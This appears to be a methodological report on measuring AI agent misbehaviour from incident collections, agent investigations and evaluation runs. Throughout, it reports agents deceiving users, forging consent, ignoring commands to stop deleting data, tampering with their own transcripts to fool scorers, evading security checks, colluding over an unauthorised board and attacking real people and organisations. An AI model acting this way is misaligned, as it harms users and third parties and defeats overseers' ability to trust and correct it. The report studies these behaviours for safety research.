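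A cheap language model filtered the posts first. The researchers told it to keep anything doubtful, because at this stage missing a real incident was worse than keeping an irrelevant post. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each remaining post and its images and scored the post from 0 to 9. But the researchers told this model to choose the lower score and assume an ordinary error when in doubt. They kept posts that scored at least 5, removed those that described experiments, and merged posts about the same event.

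| Stage | Number remaining | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts matching the search | 3,391,950 | |
| Reports that passed the first cut | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Reports scoring at least 5 | 895 | 0.5% |
| Unique incidents | 698 | 78% |

Merging reports of the same event mattered because some events were reported many times. Of the 895 reports, 112 were about one agent that bulk-deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while ignoring her commands to stop. The software also merged some separate events, including six occasions when Claude deleted different people's data. The researchers separated these by hand, but they checked only groups of three or more posts.

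Of the 698 incidents, 516 (almost three-quarters) scored 5, the lowest score that qualifies. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. It therefore requires both misalignment (the system's actions or aims differ from what its user or developer intended) and covertness (the system conceals them). But a post qualified if it had credible evidence of either trait, and a score of 5 requires behaviour that looks like "misalignment and/or covertness". The researchers accordingly call the 698 incidents "scheming-related", and treating them all as cases of scheming would overcount it.

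This is another rule that an incident can meet by having either of two traits, here misalignment or covertness. The scoring model also rated each trait separately for each post, from none to very high, but the paper doesn't report how many incidents had each combination of ratings. If 100 of the 698 incidents had both traits, 450 had only misalignment and 148 had only covertness, the correlation between the traits (phi) would be −0.70.

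The paper's list of examples doesn't supply the missing information, because its headings overlap. One case listed under "misalignment" also involves covertness. Claude wrote itself a message approving the launch of a website, launched it, and then falsely claimed that the user had sent the message.

### What the score measures

The score combines the agent's behaviour with the quality of the evidence. Under the scoring instructions, a well-documented minor incident should score higher than a dramatic claim without evidence, and a post without a transcript should score zero. The average score therefore doesn't measure average severity, and scores could rise simply because people began posting clearer screenshots.

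A further problem is that the guide assigns a 5 when the evidence is partial, the behaviour is fairly minor or there are doubts about credibility. An incident with complete and credible evidence can score 5 only if the behaviour was minor, because a more serious case would score higher, while an incident with partial evidence can score 5 even if the behaviour was serious. Anyone who studied these 516 incidents alone would probably find that the best-documented ones were the mildest.

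Evidence of both misalignment and covertness is one of the things that can raise a score to 8. If future high-scoring incidents often combine the two, part of the reason will be that the guide allows a higher score for the combination. The only incident to score 8 so far involved an agent that submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and published a blog post attacking the maintainer who rejected it. The researchers classify this as strategic misalignment. The attack was public, but some posts about the incident stressed that the agent had also resubmitted its code under another persona.

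The instructions also exclude false statements unless there is evidence that they served a purpose. This sensibly keeps out ordinary mistakes, which language models make often. But nearly every fabrication left in the collection looks purposeful, so readers can't use it to estimate what share of all fabrications are purposeful.

To check the scoring, two experts and nine language models scored the same 52 posts. Weighted kappa, the measure of agreement, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Claude Opus 4.6 and the experts' combined judgement. This is good evidence that the model applies the scale much as the experts do.

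The test on 52 posts is weaker evidence that most of the 698 incidents are genuine. The researchers chose those posts to include examples of each behaviour, whereas only about one in 200 of the reports that the model scored received a 5. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to one irrelevant report in every 400, about 460 of the 895 reports that scored 5 would be false. A test on 52 posts can't rule out an error rate that low. The researchers accept that some inauthentic reports may remain, and that it is often hard to distinguish scheming from an agent that is bad at following instructions.

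What people choose to post could also explain why Shaffer Shane and colleagues found the more severe harms difficult to verify as strategic scheming. In one severe case, Google's coding tool Antigravity misread an instruction to clear a cache and wiped a user's entire drive, including years of photographs. In a much less damaging case, an agent failed to start another model, Claude Opus, and pretended to be that model for seven hours.

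People will complain about a wiped drive whether or not the agent meant to wipe it. They have less reason to post about an incident that did no damage, unless the agent did something strange, such as impersonating another model. So even if harm and scheming were unrelated in ordinary use, harmful incidents posted on X would tend to involve less scheming than harmless ones. The researchers may be right that current agents do most of their damage through incompetence, but their collection isn't a strong test of that explanation.

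### The 4.9-fold rise

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month of the study (12 October to 12 November 2025) and 319 in the last (9 February to 12 March 2026), a 4.9-fold rise. Reports that passed the initial screening rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to about 53,450. Posts that mentioned AI and expressed a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold.

Chance is a very unlikely explanation. The researchers' main test gives a probability of about 5 in a trillion for a difference this large if the underlying rate of incidents had stayed the same. A regression across the whole period estimated growth of 47% a month. After the researchers allowed for the volume of both kinds of post, the remaining trend was equivalent to about 27% a month. But these calculations can't tell whether agents misbehaved more or people posted a larger share of the incidents, because the count, like any raw count,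 depends on usage and reporting as well as behaviour:

incidents counted = agent runs × share of runs with misbehaviour × share of those incidents that enter the collection

Quite different changes could multiply to 4.9.

| | Agents misbehave more | People use agents more | People also report more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | × 1.63 | × 4.9 | × 2.5 |
| Share of runs with misbehaviour | × 3 | × 1 | × 0.8 |
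| Share of incidents that enter the collection | × 1 | × 1 | × 2.45 |
| Incidents counted | × 4.9 | × 4.9 | × 4.9 |

If selection was stable, then the last share didn't change and the number of incidents among the people the search covers rose 4.9-fold. That rise would matter to anyone responsible for cleaning up after agents, but it wouldn't show that a typical run had become riskier, because nobody knows how many runs there were. Agents behave exactly as they did before in the second column, and better in the third.

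The comparison with the 1.7-fold rise is meant to correct for changes in reporting, and it would if those changes affected all posts about scheming equally. More people on X, or more general interest in AI, would raise both counts. Dividing one rise by the other leaves a 2.9-fold increase.

However, the larger count provides very little information about the people who post well-documented incidents, because their posts are such a small part of it. The last month had 254 more incidents than the first. If a new habit among programmers of posting screenshots had produced all of them, they would have raised the first month's 31,159 reports by only 0.8%, so the 1.7-fold rise in reports would have looked almost the same without them.

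Several things could have changed who posted and what they posted. The search terms include OpenClaw, a framework for running agents, which came out in November 2025, after the study had begun. New products attract early users, who may be especially keen to show others what their agents do. Publicity about the matplotlib incident, which happened in mid-February, in the last month of the study, may also have encouraged people to share similar experiences.

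Better evidence could also have raised many posts to the threshold score of 5. There were 3.4 times as many incidents at a score of 5 as at 6. If the same ratio held between 4 and 5, about 1,750 incidents would have scored 4 and been left out. If clearer screenshots had raised a tenth of these to 5, the collection would have gained about 175 incidents, even if no agent had behaved differently.

A more lenient scoring threshold seems a less likely cause of drift, because the same model applied the same scoring guide throughout. Merging duplicates may even have hidden some growth. The software merged posts about the same product and type of action if they were at most 60 days apart and shared some wording. As incidents become more frequent, separate ones are more likely to meet these conditions by chance.

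Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the rise could reflect a greater tendency to scheme, but it could also reflect wider deployment, more extensive use or changes in reporting. They state that their method can't reliably track changes in the tendency to scheme over time.

### The counts for summer 2026

The researchers' prototype became the Loss of Control Observatory, which their employer, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, runs with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The Observatory recorded 158 incidents for June and 306 for July, and a total of 1,664 by 9 August, according to a Chinese news report (新浪网, *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%*, 2026). In some of the new cases, agents forged a user's consent. One agent imitated its user's writing style in a fake instruction to delete a directory of source code.

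The July figure is nearly double the June one, and newspapers led with that comparison. The daily averages give a different impression.

| Period in 2026 | Incidents per day |
|---|---|
| Peak in March | 10.5 |
| June | 5.3 |
| July | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August | 11.3 |

The daily rate in June was about half the March peak. The July average was slightly below that peak, and the figure for the 30 days to 7 August was about 8% above it. Depending on the months compared, an analyst would have reported that incidents had halved (March to June) or doubled (June to July).

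If the daily count had kept growing at the earlier rate of 47% a month, it would have risen from about 10 incidents in late February to nearly 70 by late July. The Observatory counted about 11. Either the rapid growth over the winter was temporary, or something in the collection changed afterwards. A change in models could explain a fall followed by a recovery, but so could changes in how many people used agents, how many of them posted, or how the Observatory searched, and the daily counts alone can't show which explanation is right.

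According to Eastern Eye (2026), software developers posted most of the cases recorded in 2026, and the Observatory believes its figures underestimate the true scale of the problem. That is probably correct for the total, since most people who see an agent misbehave won't post about it on X. The trend could still be misleading, because even if every month's count is far too low, the counts can rise or fall for reasons other than a change in how often agents misbehave.

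Companies that run agents could supply some of the missing information from their own logs. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the Observatory wants AI companies to monitor and disclose serious loss of control incidents. If the companies also published how many runs they had monitored, researchers could calculate how often these incidents occur per run.

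### Ledgers and the delay before disclosure

The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database and the ledger kept by the company Manifold Security are also devoted to agents. Manifold Security counts 59 incidents, but it sells security and so has a commercial interest in how common such failures appear. Its count would need checking against the individual entries before anyone compared it with METR's 44 or the Observatory's 1,664, which were counted under different rules.

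A ledger with dates can also be used to estimate how long incidents stay secret. Suppose the median delay between incident and disclosure is 70 days for the entries in a ledger. The median for all agent incidents is probably longer, because the ledger leaves out those that haven't been disclosed yet. For example, an incident that happened 60 days ago and will take 200 days to come out isn't in the ledger.

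The effect is easy to calculate if incidents were spread evenly over the past year. An incident with a delay of x days is in the ledger only if it happened at least x days ago, and the chance of that is (365 − x) / 365.

| Delay before disclosure | Chance that the incident is already in the ledger |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 92% |
| 70 days | 81% |
| 180 days | 51% |
| 300 days | 18% |

An incident with a 30-day delay is about five times as likely to be in the ledger as one with a 300-day delay, so short delays are over-represented.

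If every secret incident had the same chance of becoming public on any given day, and the true median delay were 139 days, then after a year the ledger would contain 54% of that year's incidents. Their median delay would be about 70 days, half the true one. If the ledger had 59 entries, about 50 more incidents from the same year would still be secret.

The error would be larger if incidents had become more frequent during the year, because more of them would be recent. It would be small if most delays were short and the ledger covered many years, but agents haven't been in wide use that long.

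The same effect can create a false trend. An incident from the last 90 days can't have a recorded delay of more than 90 days, while one from a year ago can have a delay of up to a year. A chart of the median delay by date of incident will therefore slope downwards at the end, as if companies had become quicker to disclose. A fairer comparison would use the share of incidents that became public within, say, 90 days, counting only incidents at least that old. Even this share would be too high, because the total would leave out incidents that are still secret.

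Some incidents never become public. If 40% stay secret permanently and the other 60% follow the pattern above, it takes 358 days for half of all incidents to become public, about five times the ledger's median of 70 days. If more than half stay secret permanently, the share that is public never reaches half. The ledger could still show a median of 70 days, because a delay can be calculated only for disclosed incidents.

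## Investigations of single incidents and records of complete test runs

AI companies and their testers hold far more detailed records than any public collection of agent failures contains. They published part of this material in 2026. Some publications reconstruct one incident in depth, while others report on every run of a test, including the runs in which nothing went wrong.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed incidents in 2026 in which agents went outside the limits set for them. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes a growing string of such disclosures, all from cybersecurity evaluations, which test how well a model can break into computer systems. These incidents were disclosed because an agent breached a boundary, so they include no cases without a breach.

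The disclosed breaches also all happened in cybersecurity tests, where they may be more likely to be noticed. Testers have a reason to read an agent's transcript, whereas an office worker who asks an agent to tidy a spreadsheet may never look at one. The shared setting therefore doesn't show that cybersecurity tests make agents more likely to commit breaches. Press claims that companies have kept tens of thousands of further episodes secret are unconfirmed, and even a confirmed count wouldn't give a rate without the total number of runs.

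### Comparing agents within one incident

A single incident can contain useful variation if many agents were involved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the attack on Hugging Face in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining its data.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 exchanged messages on a shared board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of these joined the attack and about 500 did not.

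All 1,200 agents had crossed one boundary by using the board, but only some joined the attack, so an analyst can examine what distinguished the 700 from the 500. The investigators lacked the transcripts to compare board users with other agents, because OpenAI selected nearly all the transcripts by searching for use of the board.

A base rate can sometimes fill that gap. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the permitted way, and Wijk and colleagues think these tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. If, for example, 80% of board users had an impossible task, compared with 35% of all agents, the odds of having one would be about seven times as high among board users. The investigators say that the agents that went looking for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks, but an exact share would allow a much better test of this explanation.

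They did not record every trait for both joiners and non-joiners.

| Trait | Transcripts examined |
|---|---|
| Joining the attack, deceiving people, evading security checks, tampering with transcripts, helping other agents, trying to alert humans | All of about 1,300 |
| Reasons for joining | 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour |
| Awareness that the attack was out of scope | 10 to 30 |

Of the 100 joiners in the second row, 97 showed interest in how the benchmark scored their work and 21 showed interest in helping other agents. Without the same figures for non-joiners, these counts can't show which motives led agents to join.

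The traits in the first row could be used to compare joiners with non-joiners, but Wijk and colleagues publish only totals for all the transcripts together. At least 96 transcripts contain clear evidence that the agent faked part of the record of its own commands. Those 96 agents would make up about 14% of joiners if they all joined, or 19% of non-joiners if none did. Anyone with the label for each transcript could calculate the actual shares in minutes.

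The result would also depend on what counts as deception. The agents that wanted to tamper with their transcripts hoped to fool an automated scorer. They often reasoned about evading automated security checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about evading people. At least 20% of agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. With 700 joiners among 1,200 agents, the highest possible phi between a trait and joining is +0.12 if 2% of agents have the trait, +0.42 if 20% have it and +0.85 if half have it.

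Comparing all 700 joiners with all 500 non-joiners would be misleading, because many of the 500 probably had little chance to join. When the attack began, 533 agents had been active on the board for at least four hours. Over 90% of them quickly took part, so at most about 50 of the non-joiners came from this group. Many of the other 450 had probably stopped running before the attack or reached the board too late.

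Suppose the agents present at the start of the attack had run for longer than the others, and 30% of them had tampered with their transcripts at some point, compared with 10% of the rest. Suppose also that tampering had nothing to do with joining.

| | Tampered, among joiners | Tampered, among non-joiners |
|---|---|---|
| Present when the attack began | 144 of 480 (30%) | 16 of 53 (30%) |
| Other agents | 22 of 220 (10%) | 45 of 447 (10%) |
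| All | 166 of 700 (24%) | 61 of 500 (12%) |

In the bottom row, joiners seem twice as likely to have tampered. The whole difference comes from how long each agent ran, which is another case of Simpson's paradox. An analyst can avoid this by comparing only agents that were present and able to join, but that leaves about 50 non-joiners. A rate of 30% among 53 agents has a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 44%, even if the agents acted independently.

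### Agents that share a model and a message board

The agents did not act independently. About 95% of those involved in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released. They had tasks from the same benchmark and read each other's messages. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that originated with that agent.

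The attack spread through messages. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part before one of them confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems, and the share then rose quickly to over 90%. Hundreds of agents decided to join partly in response to the same news.

Statisticians allow for this by estimating an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would give equally precise results:

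effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of agents, m is the size of each group of connected agents, and ρ measures how alike agents in the same group are, from 0 (no more alike than agents in different groups) to 1 (identical). If the 1,200 agents formed groups of 50 with a ρ of 0.2, they would provide about as much information as 111 independent agents. If all 1,200 formed one group, they would provide about as much as 10, even with a ρ of only 0.1.

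Because the agents shared messages, a comparison between them could show which ones joined once the others had started, but not what any of them would have done alone. The incident also provides only one case for estimating how often a group of agents with a shared message board attacks an outside company.

### Selection inside the case file

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of intrusion, and they nearly had to work from this much more selective set. The search favoured agents that had joined the attack, so the set would have shown little variation in whether agents joined.

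Wijk and colleagues tested how complete the set was by choosing messages at random from the board and looking in the set for the agents that wrote them. Most of the agents that wrote the messages about the attack were missing. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the agent activity. It then supplied 1,196 transcripts that matched a simple search for the board's address. Some of these were already in the first set.

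With the larger set, the investigators linked 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent whose transcript they had, although some links were only likely. They conclude that these agents wrote "well over 95%" of the relevant messages. That is slightly too confident, since a result of 99 in 100 is compatible with a true share as low as about 94.5%.

The check also measures coverage of messages rather than agents, so an agent that posted 500 messages is 500 times as likely to come up as one that posted a single message, and an agent that only read the board can't come up at all. If quiet agents were less likely to join the attack, any missing transcripts would come mostly from agents that didn't join, which are already the hardest to study.

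Labelling errors could also affect the comparison. The investigators used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to label the transcripts, although other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. One search returned ten cases of agents considering whether to alert humans, of which only three to six were genuine. The search for faked commands missed some known examples. Errors that are equally common in both groups usually weaken an association. But if joiners' transcripts were longer and harder to follow, their labels could be less accurate than those of non-joiners, which could weaken an association or create a false one.

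### Rates from a complete set of runs

A test that logs every run avoids part of this problem because the uneventful runs are already on file. The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026. The exercise placed seven models in simulated computer networks with live internet access. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, spread over 10 runs, in which agents targeted real people and organisations on the real internet. Staff reviewed the full set of runs after AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one system.

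AISI attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two, both in the same run, to GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The odds of an unsanctioned action were nine times as high for Mythos 5 as for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the runs were independent, as the intervals assume, chance would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time. But AISI found that one agent had left public messages, accounts and other material that later agents found and reused. If five of the nine Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions would have stayed within bounds without that material, the count would be 4 of 43 for Mythos 5 against 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol,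 and chance would produce such a gap more than a third of the time. The evidence that Mythos 5 was more prone to these actions therefore depends on how many runs went wrong independently.

The overall 8.2% also depends on how many runs each model had, and Mythos 5 had over a third of them. If all seven models had been run equally often and each had kept its own rate, the overall figure would have been 3.4%. In a separate analysis of cheating across its evaluations, AISI found that the amount and methods differed widely between models, so a rate averaged over several models may not describe any of them. AISI thinks that training techniques matter as well as capability.

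AISI's complete record could help test explanations for the breaches. Some prompts contained a mistake that led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within its permitted scope. Suppose that 30 of the 122 runs had this mistake and that 6 of those included unsanctioned action, compared with 4 of the other 92. The rates would be 20% and 4%, with a phi of +0.25. AISI says some agents took unsanctioned action even when they had the instructions they needed, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

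An analyst could also use the record to check whether breaches and deception go together in this test. In the most serious breach, an agent used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer. To calculate phi, the analyst would need to check for deception in the 112 runs without a breach as carefully as in the 10 with one. If agents deceived someone in 5 of the 10 and 6 of the 112, phi would be +0.43. Scoring a few runs differently would change phi noticeably.

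### What the denominator leaves out

The 122 runs are a complete record of one exercise under conditions that AISI chose. AISI had switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking, and had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. The tasks were also hard. AISI warns that it cannot yet say how likely this behaviour is in other contexts. An office that uses a released model with its filters on can't take 8.2% as an estimate of its own risk.

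The total number of runs was published because of the breach; an evaluation in which nothing went wrong doesn't lead to an incident report. If the true rate of unsanctioned action were 1 in 1,000 runs, only about 11% of independent evaluations of 122 runs would contain any unsanctioned action, and the average rate in those evaluations would be 0.87%, nearly nine times too high. This effect can't explain ten affected runs out of 122 unless the runs heavily influenced one another, but the true rate across all of AISI's hacking tests could still be well below 8.2%. AISI is auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour, which would help correct the estimate.

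The count also depends on what an agent must violate for its action to be included. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. AISI acknowledges that it did not specifically tell the agents not to use the open internet in this way or deceive people. All 19 actions would probably meet METR's criterion, which is that an action is clearly against the user's intention. A collection that required an agent to break an explicit instruction might include fewer.

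AISI also can't tell for certain when the agents understood that their actions were real and not part of the exercise. An analyst could therefore count the actions but would struggle to score them on a scale such as METR's, which grades how far an agent *knowingly* exceeded its limits.

### Tests that rank the same models differently

The choice of conditions can reverse a comparison between models. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) gave the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

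OpenAI found the opposite in a simulation of its staff's coding work, where Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives more figures from OpenAI's report on Astra.

| Test and behaviour counted | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulation: unsanctioned supply-chain attacks | 29.2% | 6.3% |
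| OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks: more serious flags | 34 of 54,218 (0.06%) | 73 of 54,218 (0.13%) |
| Another OpenAI test: going beyond the authorised target | 0% | 48% |

These results are consistent with each other. AISI used hard tasks on which earlier attempts had failed, while most coding work presumably gives an agent less reason to look for a forbidden workaround. Astra may behave better in ordinary work and worse when it is stuck. The tests also counted different things. Socket notes that in OpenAI's coding simulation, Astra had fewer flags overall but more for searching for passwords and other credentials.

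Which model misbehaves more in practice would then depend on how often its users give it tasks like AISI's. Treat the behaviours in the first two rows as equivalent for the sake of the calculation, and suppose that a share w of real tasks resembles AISI's while the rest resemble OpenAI's coding tasks. The two models have the same overall rate when

0.229 × w = 0.00072 × (1 − w)

The two models would misbehave equally often overall if the share of tasks resembling AISI's hard ones, w, were about 0.3%, or 1 in 320. At that share, Astra's extra misbehaviour on the hard tasks balances Sol's on the ordinary ones. If the share were higher, Astra would misbehave more often overall, even though it did better on the ordinary tasks. Neither test measures w, so neither can show which model would misbehave less often at a particular company.

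Readers also cannot judge how precise a percentage is without the run count. A rate of 29.2% could come from 14 of 48 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 43%, or from 140 of 480, with an interval of 25% to 33%. More runs would narrow the interval but would not make the test conditions more typical. OpenAI adds that a model may recognise that it is in a test and may then behave differently than it would elsewhere.

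### The data an analyst would need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what investigators should be able to obtain after an agent causes harm. It groups possible causes into the system itself, such as its training data; the agent's context, such as hidden instructions on a web page; and the agent's thinking, such as a misread request. To tell these apart, investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system, access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Incident databases built from public sources usually lack material such as the user's prompts and the agent's written reasoning.

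METR wants investigators to establish much the same facts. The Decoder reports that METR's list includes which safeguards were in place, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour.

These proposals are for explaining past incidents. An analyst who wants to know which traits occur together needs the same data on ordinary runs, or at least on a random sample of them. The 2026 investigations suggest what each run's record should include.

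| Item to record | Why the analyst needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model, settings and active filters | AISI's 8.2% combines models with very different rates |
| The task, and whether a permitted solution existed | Impossible tasks may have encouraged breaches at both OpenAI and AISI |
| Permissions and explicit prohibitions | Two analysts can count breaches differently if the boundary was unwritten |
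| Start, finish and reason for stopping | An agent that stopped early may have had no chance to join an attack |
| Time of each action | A lie told before a breach can't have been a response to it |
| Contact with other agents or material they left | Connected runs are worth fewer independent cases |
| Missing or altered sections | Missing evidence of deception doesn't show that the agent was honest |

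OpenAI's transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action. The investigators estimated the missing times from clock readings the agents happened to see. In their main check, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. They warn that this check over-represented parts of the transcripts with frequent clock readings. With these estimates, an analyst could place most agents' actions within the attack but, for some agents, could not tell whether a lie came before or after a breach.

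Missing sections are harder to repair. The agents' software environments sometimes reset, which erased recent activity, and some transcripts ended too early. Agents had also inserted false results into about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments of this kind, but could not rule out subtler ones. To score an agent's honesty, an analyst needs a log that the agent can't edit.

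Cost limits how many ordinary runs an analyst can examine in this depth. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of AI processing on 1,300 transcripts, or roughly $300 each. At that price, reading 30,000 transcripts would cost over $9 million, while a random sample of 1,000 uneventful runs would cost about $300,000.

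## Checking a collection before scoring it

An analyst should find out whether a collection can answer a question about correlations before paying experts to score it in full. The check has eight steps, and the first two need no scoring.

Suppose a software firm's monitoring software opens a form whenever a coding agent acts outside its permissions, and the engineer on duty either files the form or closes it. Engineers filed 400 forms in six months. A review team skimmed them and listed the 40 that showed "serious deception, serious harm, or some of both". The firm now wants to score each incident for breach (0 or 1) and for deception, harm and persistence (0 for none, 1 for mild, 2 for serious) to learn which of these traits go together. Persistence means how long the agent kept trying after something blocked it.

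### The rule, the scores and a pilot

Step 1 is to write the criterion as a condition on the scores. The team's phrase becomes

breach = 1 and deception + harm ≥ 2

Writing out the inclusion condition can show that the scale is ambiguous. The AI Incident Database accepts "near harm", for which Paeth and colleagues give the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. That event scores 0 on a scale of actual harm but might score 2 on a scale of danger. The same rule therefore allows zeros on the scale of actual harm but not on the scale of danger.

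Step 2 is to ask of each score whether a case at zero could have entered, and to label the score accordingly.

| Score | Could a case at zero have entered? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | No, because only a breach opens a form | Fixed |
| Deception | Only with serious harm | Narrowed |
| Harm | Only with serious deception, and engineers are more likely to file a form when something broke | Narrowed, and tied to reporting |
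| Persistence | Yes, because the form opens before anyone knows whether the agent will persist | Free, for now |

One condition narrows both deception and harm, so the analyst should already expect a false negative link between them.

The label "tied to reporting" applies when the rule would admit an event that scores zero, but such events seldom come to light. In collections that rely on the press, the label can apply to how suddenly a harm appeared and to the size of the company. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns about suddenness. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' risk disclosures, makes the point about company size.

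Whether an incident did harm can be almost completely tied to how it surfaced. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) sorts the 487 records in Enkrypt AI's published registry by how each event surfaced. Real harm occurred in 179 of the 202 attacks seen in the wild and failures without an attacker (89%), but in only 5 of the 285 flaws disclosed to vendors and research demonstrations (2%). Anything that correlates with harm in this registry may therefore do so only because it correlates with how events surfaced.

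Step 3 is to score a few cases, count how many levels of each score appear, and cross-tabulate the scores in pairs. Suppose the analyst scores 10 of the 40 incidents, chosen at random. Breach has the same value in all 10, so scoring it in the other 30 would be wasted effort. The table of deception against harm has four empty cells. Three are structural zeros, because the criterion excludes totals below 2. The fourth, mild deception with serious harm, is a sampling zero: such cases can exist, but none was sampled. The full list has three of them, and a random sample of 10 would miss all three about 41% of the time.

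The analyst has to record the two kinds of zero differently. SAS, the maker of a statistics package, shows this with data on which of six squirrel monkeys displayed to which. A monkey can't display to itself, so the cells that pair each monkey with itself are structural zeros, and SAS enters them as missing. It keeps the zeros for pairs that could have interacted but didn't.

### What unrelated scores would look like

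After the pilot, suppose the firm pays for deception and harm scores on all 40 incidents.

| | No harm | Mild harm | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | forbidden | forbidden | 12 |
| Mild deception | forbidden | 5 | 3 |
| Serious deception | 12 | 3 | 5 |

The correlation between the deception and harm scores is −0.68. In step 4, the analyst works out what correlation the criterion would have produced if deception and harm were unrelated. The analyst draws the two scores independently for thousands of simulated reports, discards the reports that fail the criterion, and calculates the correlation among the rest.

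The draws require an assumption about how common each score was among all the reports, which can be estimated from the list. The 20 incidents with serious deception qualified whatever their harm score. Twelve of them involved no harm, and the other eight divide fairly evenly between mild and serious. If the traits were independent, harm scores among all the reports would be about 60% none, 20% mild and 20% serious. The 20 incidents with serious harm suggest the same shares for deception. Independent draws with these shares give a correlation of −0.71 after the criterion removes the low totals, and most simulated lists of 40 fall between about −0.85 and −0.55. The −0.71 is the null value, the correlation to expect if the traits are unrelated among all the reports, and the observed −0.68 is very close to it.

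An ordinary shuffle test would give a very different answer, because it compares the real list with lists that couldn't exist. It keeps the deception scores in place, reassigns the harm scores at random, and repeats this many times to see what correlations arise by chance. The average shuffle creates about eight incidents whose two scores total less than 2, which the team would never have listed. The shuffled correlations centre on zero, with 95% of them between about −0.31 and +0.31, so −0.68 looks far too strong to be chance.

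Tenzer, Mandel and Zuk (2019), in *Testing Independence under Biased Sampling*, work out the correct shuffle. If the criterion either admits or excludes each case, the analyst uses only shuffles in which every case still qualifies. For the invented list, 99% of these shuffles give a correlation between −0.78 and −0.64. If some cases merely have a better chance of entry than others, the analyst weights each shuffle by the product of its cases' chances of entry. Tenzer and colleagues also quote a 1913 study of disabled children that compared each child's place in the family with the size of the family. A third child must come from a family of at least three, so the two numbers would correlate even if they were otherwise unrelated.

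Simulating from assumed shares is riskier than shuffling, because the shares may be wrong. Tenzer and colleagues tested a simulation method that, for one common kind of selection, assumes both variables have the same distribution. When that assumption held and the real correlation was +0.5, the method detected the link in every simulated sample. But it falsely reported a link in 99.6% of one set of samples where the distributions differed and the variables were unrelated. An analyst who simulates should try several plausible sets of shares and see how much the null value changes.

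### Quasi-independence

Leo Goodman developed a test for tables with missing cells in *The Analysis of Cross-Classified Data* (1968). Two traits are independent if the expected count in every cell is a row factor multiplied by a column factor. They are quasi-independent if this holds in every cell where cases are allowed. The test estimates the factors from the allowed cells, adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over those cells, and compares the total with the chi-square distribution, which shows how large the total would usually be by chance.

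The comparison depends on the degrees of freedom, the number of ways the table could still depart from the model once the analyst has fitted the factors. For a table with R rows and C columns, this is normally

(R − 1)(C − 1) − number of forbidden cells

The invented table has 2 × 2 − 3 = 1 degree of freedom. The 12 incidents without deception must all have serious harm, and the 12 without harm must all have serious deception, so the model fits those two cells exactly whatever the data. Only the block of 5, 3, 3 and 5 can differ from the model, which expects 4 in each cell. The chi-squared total is 1.0, below the 3.84 threshold for significance at 5%.

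With counts this small, the chi-square comparison is only approximate. Aoki and Takemura describe an alternative for sparse tables in *Markov chain Monte Carlo exact tests for incomplete two-way contingency tables*. A computer makes many small changes to the table, preserving its row and column totals and its forbidden cells, and counts how often the result departs from quasi-independence at least as much as the original table does. The invented table is simple enough to calculate this probability directly. It is 0.62, so the list contains no evidence against quasi-independence.

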